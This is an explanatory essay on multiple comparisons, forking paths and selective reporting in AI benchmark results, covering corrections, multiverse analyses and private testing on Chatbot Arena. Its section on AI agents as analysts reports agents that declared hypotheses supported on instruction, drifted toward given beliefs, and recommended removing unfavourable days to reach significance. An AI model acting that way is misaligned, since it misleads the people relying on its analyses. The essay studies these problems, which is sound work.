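A very small p-value is safer because it can pass a Bonferroni correction even if the developer ran many tests. A p-value of 0.0001 passes with up to 500 tests, so readers may need only a rough upper limit on the number. But they cannot assume that authors have corrected for multiple tests. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* found that only 85 of 300 trials in major medical journals did so in all their primary analyses.

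Publishing only the best results misleads readers even without significance tests. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally good rival on 15 benchmarks, and the chance errors in the comparisons are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the new model's six best results will be 1.74, 1.25, 0.95, 0.71, 0.52 and 0.34. If the developer publishes only these six, the new model appears to lead by an average of 0.92 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, that is a lead of 1.4 points.

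This false advantage grows as the developer runs more benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the advantage divided by 0.41, the standard deviation of an average of six unselected results.

| Benchmarks run | Average of the best six | Apparent standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 3.3 |

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, so picking the six most favourable of 15 metrics is typically enough to make two equally good models look significantly different.

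Redundant metrics leave less room for this kind of selection. If the chance errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of their variance raises or lowers all the results together. The developer can select only on the other half, so the false advantage from picking six of 15 falls from 0.92 to 0.65. However, similar metrics may do little to stop a system from exploiting the flaws they share.

In practice, the new model will be truly better on some benchmarks and worse on others, and the developer's selection will favour those where it is better. Rerunning the six published benchmarks with fresh questions would remove the effect of luck but leave these real strengths, so the result would be correct for those six and still misleading about all fifteen. Each benchmark can also produce several results, depending on choices such as the prompt, which gives the developer more results to choose from.

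### Any, all or the average

The number of metrics matters less than the rule for turning their results into a decision. In drug trials, the FDA requires a correction when success on any one of several measures would be enough. For example, a burn treatment might count as effective if it speeds healing or reduces scarring, so it gets two chances to succeed by luck.

No correction is necessary when a product must succeed on every measure, as when a migraine drug has to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Suppose a developer will claim that a model has improved on all twenty metrics only if all twenty tests are significant at the 5% level. If any metric has not improved, the developer can make this false claim only if that metric's test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the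 other nineteen tests show.

This rule reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Two independent tests with 80% power both succeed 64% of the time, and twenty all succeed about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all twenty, each test would need 98.9% power, which takes about 2.5 times as many questions. Positive correlation between the tests reduces this loss. The FDA does not allow companies to make up for lost power by loosening the threshold on each measure, because that would weaken the evidence for each effect that the drug must have.

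A developer can also average the metrics and run a single test, which needs no correction either. The table compares the rules for twenty independent, equally noisy metrics. Each test is for improvement at the 5% level and has 80% power when the model has improved.

| Rule for success | No metric improved | One metric improved | All metrics improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test significant, no correction | 64% | 92% | over 99% |
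| Any test significant, Bonferroni | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| All tests significant | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1% |
| Average significant | 5% | 14% | over 99% |

Averaging works well when a model improves a little on everything, but it usually misses an improvement on a single metric. It can also hide a decline. The FDA warns that a combined measure can show a benefit even when its most important part got worse, and it asks for results on each part.

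*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines the "any" and "all" rules. A change to the app has to improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played. There must also be evidence that no guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, has fallen by more than a set margin. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that only the tests of success metrics need a stricter significance level. The guardrail tests instead need larger experiments, because a good change has to pass all of them.

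Requiring evidence of no harm on every guardrail is stricter than testing for harm and finding none. A Bonferroni correction protects readers from exaggerated benefits, but it can also lead a developer to overlook real harms. If a developer applies it to twenty tests for harm, the power of each falls from 80% to 37%, and the model is more likely to pass.

The "all" rule also depends on a fixed list of metrics. If developers may drop any metric that fails, they can report success on every remaining metric as long as at least one passes, which is equivalent to using the "any" rule without a correction.

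### Are corrections necessary at all?

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, the epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argues against these corrections because lowering the rate of false positives raises the rate of missed effects. Rothman thinks scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also objects that the corrections treat chance as the first explanation for everything researchers observe, although nature follows regular laws.

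The corrections make real effects easier to miss, as the fall in power from 80% to 37% shows. But they do not assume that every result is due to chance. Frane, replying to Rothman and other critics, notes that Bonferroni and many similar methods keep their guarantee even if only some of the null hypotheses are true.

A narrower objection, from *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), is that researchers need a correction for a joint claim, such as "the model improved on at least one of these metrics", but not for separate claims about individual metrics. If a developer set out to improve coding and tested it with one metric, nineteen tests of other abilities do not weaken that result. But if the developer tested twenty abilities and advertises coding because it came out best, there were twenty chances to get a good result by luck. A reader who sees only the claim about coding cannot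 tell which of these happened.

*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* argues that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests someone ran. It recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they performed and why. That would help readers of AI evaluations a great deal, but it requires the full list of tests, and researchers who report selectively leave some out.

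Gelman and colleagues have a more ambitious alternative. They doubt that real effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong. They recommend multilevel models, which estimate all the effects together and pull each estimate towards the overall average. For equally noisy results, the rule is

adjusted estimate = average + V/(V + σ²) × (raw estimate − average)

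where V is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the true effects vary much less than the noise, the estimates move close to the average. If they vary much more, the estimates hardly move, whereas Bonferroni would still demand stronger evidence from each.

Gelman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a coaching programme in eight schools, where the true effects differed little. Ordinary comparisons showed at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With a multilevel model, these figures were 5% and 89%.

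This method works best when all the results measure the same kind of thing, as the effects in the eight schools did. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from very different areas require a more complicated model, so a suite that covers coding, toxicity and translation would need one. The method also needs the unpublished results. With all 15 benchmarks from the earlier example, it would pull the estimates strongly towards an average near zero. With only the best six, which differ from one another by less than would be expected from noise, it would pull the estimates towards 0.92 and make the false advantage look more consistent than before.

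Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, attribute the dispute over multiple comparisons to differences in how much harm errors do. A research team looking for ideas loses little by following a false lead, and the FDA requires no correction for exploratory measures that aren't used to support conclusions. A company announcing that its model is the best has less excuse for not correcting, since it benefits from false positives that harm its customers.

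### Using the same test set again and again

Developers can also make many comparisons on a single benchmark by testing one version of a system after another. If they choose all the versions in advance, the usual corrections apply. But they normally look at each score before deciding what to try next, so the test set gradually influences the design of the system.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how chance can produce a favourable result. They gave each of 20,000 examples a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. Then they kept the attributes whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500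 of the 10,000 would pass this check by luck. A simple classifier built from 500 attributes scored over 63% on the held-out half, because they had used that half to choose the attributes.

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a test set safely. The developer never sees the held-out examples and instead submits each question to a program called Thresholdout. If the training and held-out results are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It stops answering after too many such differences. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the classifier from overfitting to the held-out half.

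In practice, heavy reuse of a test set has sometimes done much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

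Models with higher original scores tended to lose less accuracy on the new test images. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

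The large test set probably helped. Suppose someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 models that are all truly 80% accurate, with independent chance errors. Luck would raise the winner's score by about 0.6 percentage points on a test of 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet set that researchers reused, and by about 9 points on a benchmark of 200 questions. Models tested on the same questions make correlated errors, so the real effect would be smaller in both cases, but a small benchmark can clearly be reused much less before luck distorts the results.

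Recht and colleagues' result is also historical evidence about image classifiers, and a language model may have seen the test questions during training. Even in their study, the ImageNet model that had ranked first fell to third on the new images, and the one that had ranked fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2%. The ranking as a whole held up despite years of test-set reuse, but a model could still rank first because of a difference too small to trust.

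## How do choices made within each evaluation multiply the possible results?

Even a single significance test comparing two models on one benchmark can need correction for multiple comparisons. Before running the test, the developer has to choose a prompt, a method for extracting the models' answers and a way to handle questions that crashed. If the developer would have chosen differently had the scores been different, the test had more than one chance to produce a significant result.

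### One test with many chances

Statisticians use the term "forking paths" for the many defensible analysis choices that a researcher could have made differently had the data looked different. The term comes from *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), which contrasts it with "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. A researcher on a forking path runs only one test, which seems to follow naturally from the theory, but different data would have led them to run another. The researcher need not be cheating and may not notice having made a choice.

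In one of their examples, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. Suppose the researcher looks at the averages and tests only the group with the larger apparent effect. If there is no real effect and the groups are equally large, the chance of a false positive is about 10%, the same as if the researcher had tested both groups and reported the better result.

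Two psychology studies from 2013 show how flexible such choices are. Both asked whether women behave differently when they are most fertile. One found that women wore more red or pink on days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle than on all other days. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, excluded the other days, and found a difference in voting intentions between single and married women. The researchers in the clothing study replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a result for red alone, or pink alone, would have supported the same hypothesis.

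A p-value is a probability across possible datasets, so it depends on the tests the researcher would have run on other data, even though nobody ran them. Bonferroni and similar corrections don't help, because nobody can say how many tests there would have been. Gelman and Loken accept that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large and measurements are precise. They claim that the evidence for the published findings is weaker than the p-values imply, not that the findings are false.

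Evaluators of AI systems let the results influence their choices when they investigate only disappointing scores. They may fix a genuine fault in the prompt after a low score, but they don't look for one after a high score. Suppose an evaluator has two equally good prompts, tries the second only if the first gives a score below the model's true average, and keeps the higher score. With independent, normally distributed errors, the reported score will be 0.48 standard deviations too high on average. Always trying both prompts would make it 0.56 too high, so most of the bias remains even though the evaluator tries the second prompt only half the time.

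### How fast false positives accumulate

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated the effect of four common freedoms in how researchers collect and analyze data. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, usually with 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

| Freedom | False positives at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
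|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

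If the freedoms in the first four rows were independent chances of error, their combined false-positive rate would be only about 36%. The actual rate is higher because the researcher can combine the freedoms. Three ways to measure the outcome, two sample sizes, three statistical models and four comparisons of conditions give 72 possible analyses. A stricter threshold of 1% helps, but with all four freedoms the false-positive rate is still more than 20%, when it should be 1%.

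Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms in a real experiment to get a statistically significant result that a song had made people younger. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the control group (p = 0.040). In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers, including themselves, had dropped measures or conditions to reach significance. They had thought of this as similar to jaywalking until the simulations convinced them it was more like robbing a bank.

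As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues propose that authors disclose every variable they collected and every condition they ran, and report the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. This would help keep honest researchers from deceiving themselves, though Simmons and colleagues concede that it would not stop someone determined to deceive.

### Counting the versions of one score

An AI evaluation involves at least as many choices as a psychology experiment. The table gives a small example for one benchmark.

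| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three published templates | 3 |
| Sampling settings | Low or high temperature (how random the output is) | 2 |
| Tool setup | Basic or extended set of tools | 2 |
| Answer parser, which extracts the final answer | Strict or lenient about format | 2 |
| Judge model, which marks the answer | Two AI judges | 2 |
| Subset | All questions, or only those that ran without technical errors | 2 |
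| Aggregation | Average over several attempts, or the most common answer | 2 |

Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives 192 possible scores. Only the first three choices require running the model again. The rest only require rescoring saved answers, so 12 runs can produce all 192 scores.

With five such benchmarks and separate settings for each, there are 192⁵, or about 260 billion, possible sets of results. Sixty runs are enough for the developer to find the most favourable settings for each benchmark, and together these produce the most favourable set of results. If the developer has to use the same settings everywhere, there are only 192 possible sets. Adding metrics to a report therefore gives the developer far more freedom if the settings can differ between benchmarks, and common settings, like those HELM used, remove most of that freedom.

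Choices that each have a small effect can add up to a large difference in the score. If each of the seven choices moves the score by one point, regardless of the others, the best and worst combinations are seven points apart.

### How far settings move scores

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of developers, gives measured examples in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Four popular software libraries for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, use different prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out a task in several steps, involve more choices because they need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The table combines some of Epoch AI's examples with tests of computing resources from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic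 coding evals*.

| What changed | Benchmark | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | 6 points, not statistically significant |
| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 11 points |
| Scaffold, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | 15 points |
| Connection to the model, as reported by its developer, MiniMax | tau-bench (conversations with simulated users) | 23 points |
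| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 6 points |
| Memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 points |

In the GPQA test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much, so the prompts may have made no difference. Even then, a developer who tried them all and published the 80% would have reported a score raised by random variation.

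The Terminal-Bench result came from running the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource limits. Raising the limit up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not change success rates significantly. Above that level, the model could solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages. Strict limits favor programs that use few resources, while loose ones favor heavy use of tools, and Anthropic considers both legitimate to test. It advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points on agentic benchmarks unless the setups are documented and match.

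Leaving out questions can also change a score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

The effect of one choice can depend on another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of prompting four AI judges in 27 languages. The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt, and a prompt change that raised scores with one judge could lower them with another. An evaluator who varies one setting at a time can miss such reversals.

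Readers often cannot tell which settings produced a score because, according to Epoch AI, evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature. In October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was reported to score 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap but could not identify them.

Such gaps seem to be uncommon on GPQA. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its results for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and it concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But GPQA is a simple test with few settings, so this is weak evidence about agentic benchmarks, where the scaffold alone can change a score by 15 points.

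Even a well-documented rule can favour some models. Epoch AI's capability index takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, to capture what models can do at their best. A model tested under ten settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tested under two. Epoch AI also recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A developer can defend either choice, and can pick whichever gives the better score unless it has to say which question it is answering.

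### Many analysts, many answers

The 192 scores in the example came from a list of settings, but researchers working independently also produce widely varying results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which 73 teams analysed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The choices and team characteristics that the study's organizers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, while 95.2% remained unexplained. A list of the main settings may therefore miss much of what makes results differ.

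Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, varied the choices systematically instead. They reanalysed a study of 685 software projects that had adopted continuous integration, which automatically tests each change to a program. The original study, which Cassee co-authored, found that after adopting it, developers discussed code less during reviews but made as many changes as before. Cassee and Feldt identified nine choices, such as how to divide time into periods, and ran 3,072 combinations of them.

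Only six combinations, or 0.2%, matched the original on all four outcomes. About a third failed to confirm at least one claim, a third produced at least one opposite result, and in the last third at least one statistical model could not be fitted. Changing only the length of the periods altered the overall result in 86.3% of cases, and rounding the numbers differently altered it in 2%.

The 0.2% makes the original finding look more fragile than it probably is. A full match required the right sign and significance for three quantities in each of four models, so 12 results had to agree with the original. If each agreed 60% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would agree in only 0.2% of combinations. For each of the two outcomes about discussion, roughly 20% of the combinations matched. All six full matches used 45-day periods, but the original study used 30-day ones, so apparently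 even the combinations closest to the original did not fully reproduce it. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the rerun itself.

### AI agents as analysts

Studies with dozens of human teams are slow and expensive, but AI agents can now do the same work cheaply. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on four language models analyse three datasets: the soccer data, an experiment on AI-assisted programming, and surveys about television news and political views. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but left the rest of the analysis to the agents. They used five sets of instructions, which ranged from expressing scepticism about the hypothesis to ordering the agent to find the strongest possible support for it. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

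The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the strongest instructions to find support than under the most sceptical ones. The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the runs told to seek support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others, which reduced the difference but did not remove it. Merely telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

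Two other studies used the immigration data and disagree about whether a stated belief is enough to shift the results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave some agents a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the data were shuffled to remove any real relationship between immigration and the answers. The groups started out almost identical and moved apart as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, much as Gelman and Loken describe.

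Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and found that an anti-immigration belief barely changed the average estimate. They averaged all the estimates from each run, while Miao and colleagues compared only the estimates that agents chose to report. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies also used different models and instructions.

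When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90% for Claude Code, but only from 15% to 25% for Codex. Many of the Claude Code runs that declared support had set no rule for what would count as support. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, so publishing all of them would not have prevented its change of verdict. A developer could likewise publish an accurate table of scores and still draw whatever conclusion it liked, unless it had stated beforehand what result would count as an improvement.

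Reviewers would struggle to catch this from the final reports, because the opposing conclusions mostly came from analyses that looked sound individually. In Miao and colleagues' study, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority approved 78% of those.

### Publishing every defensible result

In a multiverse analysis, like Cassee and Feldt's, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report all the results. A specification curve displays these results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath.

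Suppose a developer says that its new model beats a rival. The developer could run both models under all 192 combinations of settings and plot the new model's lead in each. If the new model is ahead in 185 of them, the claim depends little on the settings. If it is ahead in 96, and the plot shows that all 96 used the same judge, the claim depends on that judge. However, the 185 favourable results are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same questions.

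Miao and colleagues turn the curve into a number, the m-value, which measures how unusual a published result is among the defensible ones:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the published one) and (share at or above it)

If only three of the 192 combinations give a lead at least as large as the published one, the m-value is 2 × 3/192, or 0.03. An m-value reflects how much a result could vary with different choices, much as a p-value reflects how much it could vary with different data. In the immigration data, choices created more uncertainty than sampling did. The middle 95% of results from 4,392 acceptable analyses covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval.

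If the human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, which Miao and colleagues take as a sign of selective reporting. But AI agents generated the comparison analyses, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents had not tried, so some of the unusual results may reflect different expertise.

### Who decides what is defensible?

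The value of a specification curve depends on which options it includes. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse without careful selection can become an analytic "black hole". In Cassee and Feldt's study, for example, the shortest combination covered 12 periods of seven days, or 84 days, while the original study covered about two years. An analysis of 84 days cannot confirm a claim about what happened a year after the change, so its failure to do so is little evidence against that claim.

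Poor options can hide a real effect in the same way. Suppose that under 100 sound combinations of settings, a new model gives dangerous advice four percentage points more often than the old one. If the developer adds 200 combinations with a length limit so short that neither model reaches the advice, two thirds of the curve will show no difference and the median will be zero. A developer who wanted to hide the increase could present this curve as a thorough analysis.

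Near-duplicates distort a curve just as they distort an average of benchmarks. If one of two judges favours the new model, half of the results use a judge that favours it. Adding another judge with the same preference raises that share to two thirds. The m-value changes too, because it depends on how often each option appears. The developer can avoid some of these problems by letting outsiders choose the options, but the outsiders will also have to decide which ones are reasonable.

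Still, readers seem to benefit from seeing a few alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 48 people. Participants who saw a single extreme result from an AI agent relied on it too heavily and rarely thought of other ways to analyse the data, while those who saw several analyses ended up closer to the median result. Showing nine analyses instead of three helped little more, so a developer might help most readers with a small, fairly chosen sample and leave the full curve to specialists.

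Cost is no longer much of a reason to leave out the curve. Each run by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and $1.68, and mapping the analyses for one question cost about $100. Bertran and colleagues also used agents to test how much a published description leaves unspecified. They gave the agents one human team's documented choices from the soccer study, and the new estimates clustered around the team's original one. A similar check on a benchmark score could show whether the developer had disclosed the settings that mattered.

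The same ease of analysis also helps people who want a particular answer. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that helped staff analyse experiments comparing versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result. A 28-day experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended tricks such as removing days with unfavourable readings. The company now audits finished sessions for such searches.

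An audit like this requires access to the logs, which outsiders rarely have. A developer can run all 192 combinations and publish only the highest point on the curve. Even a plan published in advance proves little if the developer could already have tested the model, so *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model it will use is released.

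## Which results do AI developers publish, and which do they leave out?

If a developer runs a benchmark under 192 combinations of settings and publishes one score, outsiders can't see the other 191, so they have to start from what developers announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers named when they announced 139 models during 2025. They read press releases and blog posts, because developers use these to advertise to the public, and left out model cards and research papers. Seven of the developers were Western, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and four Chinese.

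### A different set of tests for each developer

The announcements for the 139 models named 231 benchmarks in total. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. The announcements for 27 models included no benchmarks.

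Western and Chinese developers also favoured different tests. The table ranks some popular benchmarks by a combined measure of how many developers used them and on how many models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Rank, Western developers | Rank, Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 1 | 8 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 2 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 3 | 3 |
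| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 5 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 6 | 1 |
| MMMLU | Academic subjects in several languages | 8 | 45 |

Someone comparing a Western model with a Chinese one will therefore often find results for both on mathematics and software, but less often on images or languages.

Developers did not always describe the same benchmark in the same way. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or the skills of AI agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This lets a developer use one good result to support whichever claim it wants to make, without hiding anything.

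Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks, then used them to test their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer may build a benchmark because nobody else has tested an ability it cares about, but it also chooses the tasks and can see how its models do on them before anyone else knows about the benchmark.

### Reasons for leaving a benchmark out

Baack and colleagues think that developers announce a curated selection of the benchmarks they run internally. Their data show how fragmented the announcements are, but include no record of internal tests, so the data cannot show that any developer ran a benchmark and withheld a poor score. Several innocent explanations could account for much of the fragmentation.

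About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so they could not have appeared in announcements from earlier that year. Others were too easy for the best models. MMLU, which dates from 2020, ranked first among fully open-source models and sixth among models with downloadable weights, but only 35th among closed models. That would make sense if the strongest models all score so highly on MMLU that another high score impresses nobody. The 139 models also included systems that generate images, audio or video, and a mathematics score would make no sense for most of them.

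Doubts about a benchmark's quality explain less about which results developers publish. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Still, more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 announcements came after this report.

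An outsider with access to a model could test for selection by running the benchmarks the developer left out. If models consistently did worse against their rivals on the omitted benchmarks than on the published ones, innocent explanations for the omissions would be much less convincing. Baack and colleagues did not try this, and it would be expensive for agentic benchmarks, but projects like HELM, which run every model on the same set of benchmarks, routinely produce the results needed.

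None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias, which developers usually cover in model cards.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Clearer evidence of unpublished results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 400 points should win ten votes for every one it loses, and a model that leads by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes.

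*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers were testing many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that opened about 5,800 contests between unnamed models and asked the models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main leaderboard, but none from universities. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images.

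The site shared an unreleased model's score only with its developer. The rules published by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, allowed only publicly available models on it. This kept models that readers could not use out of the rankings, but it also let a developer test 27 versions, release the best one, and leave no sign of the other 26 on the leaderboard.

### How much does choosing the best version gain?

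The gain depends on why the scores differ. If all the versions are equally good, their scores differ only by luck. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and that the best of 50 identical versions would appear 17.7 points too good. They use the square-root formula that Afrin and Shihab use as an upper bound, so the exact average for 50 normally distributed errors is lower, at about 14 points. A 14-point lead is equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equally good model. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates about 11 points for the same case, so the two sides differ little on the effect of luck.

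Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more about versions that are not equally good. In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, the best of 20 such versions scored about 50 points higher than a single version would. A summary box in their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which does not match their description of the simulation. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the versions vary, which Singh and colleagues assumed rather than measured. It also argues that the purpose of a leaderboard is to find better models.

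Both objections are partly right. Suppose that the true scores of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of Singh and colleagues' examples, and that each version receives 3,000 votes. The winner will score about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in how much visitors like the answers, and about 4 are luck. A new round of votes would reduce the winner's lead to about 43 points.

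But visitors' votes are only a proxy for quality. If some versions flatter people or format their answers more attractively, choosing the winner will favour those habits, just as best-of-n sampling favours answers the reward model overrates. The 43 points would then be a real gain in votes but not necessarily in usefulness. A developer that enters only one version also misses out on those points. LMArena says that every developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues answer the first claim with their own count, in which a few large companies did most of the private testing.

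"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment on LMArena with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena responds, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still gains four places from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their margins of error also overlapped.

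To test the effect of access to data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model with and without prompts and answers from Chatbot Arena. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. GPT-4o was the judge, on 500 fixed prompts taken from the site, and LMArena points out that this is not the same as winning human votes. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Secondary accounts sometimes attribute the 112% gain to private testing, but the experiment is evidence of tuning a model to a benchmark, not of selective reporting, in which a developer chooses among finished versions. Private testing can help a developer do both, since every unreleased version also collects visitors' prompts.

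### Llama 4

In April 2025, after private tests, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard, where it ranked second, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Meta offered a different version for download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the leaderboard version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. A small difference in score can change a model's rank by many places, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the difference between the versions.

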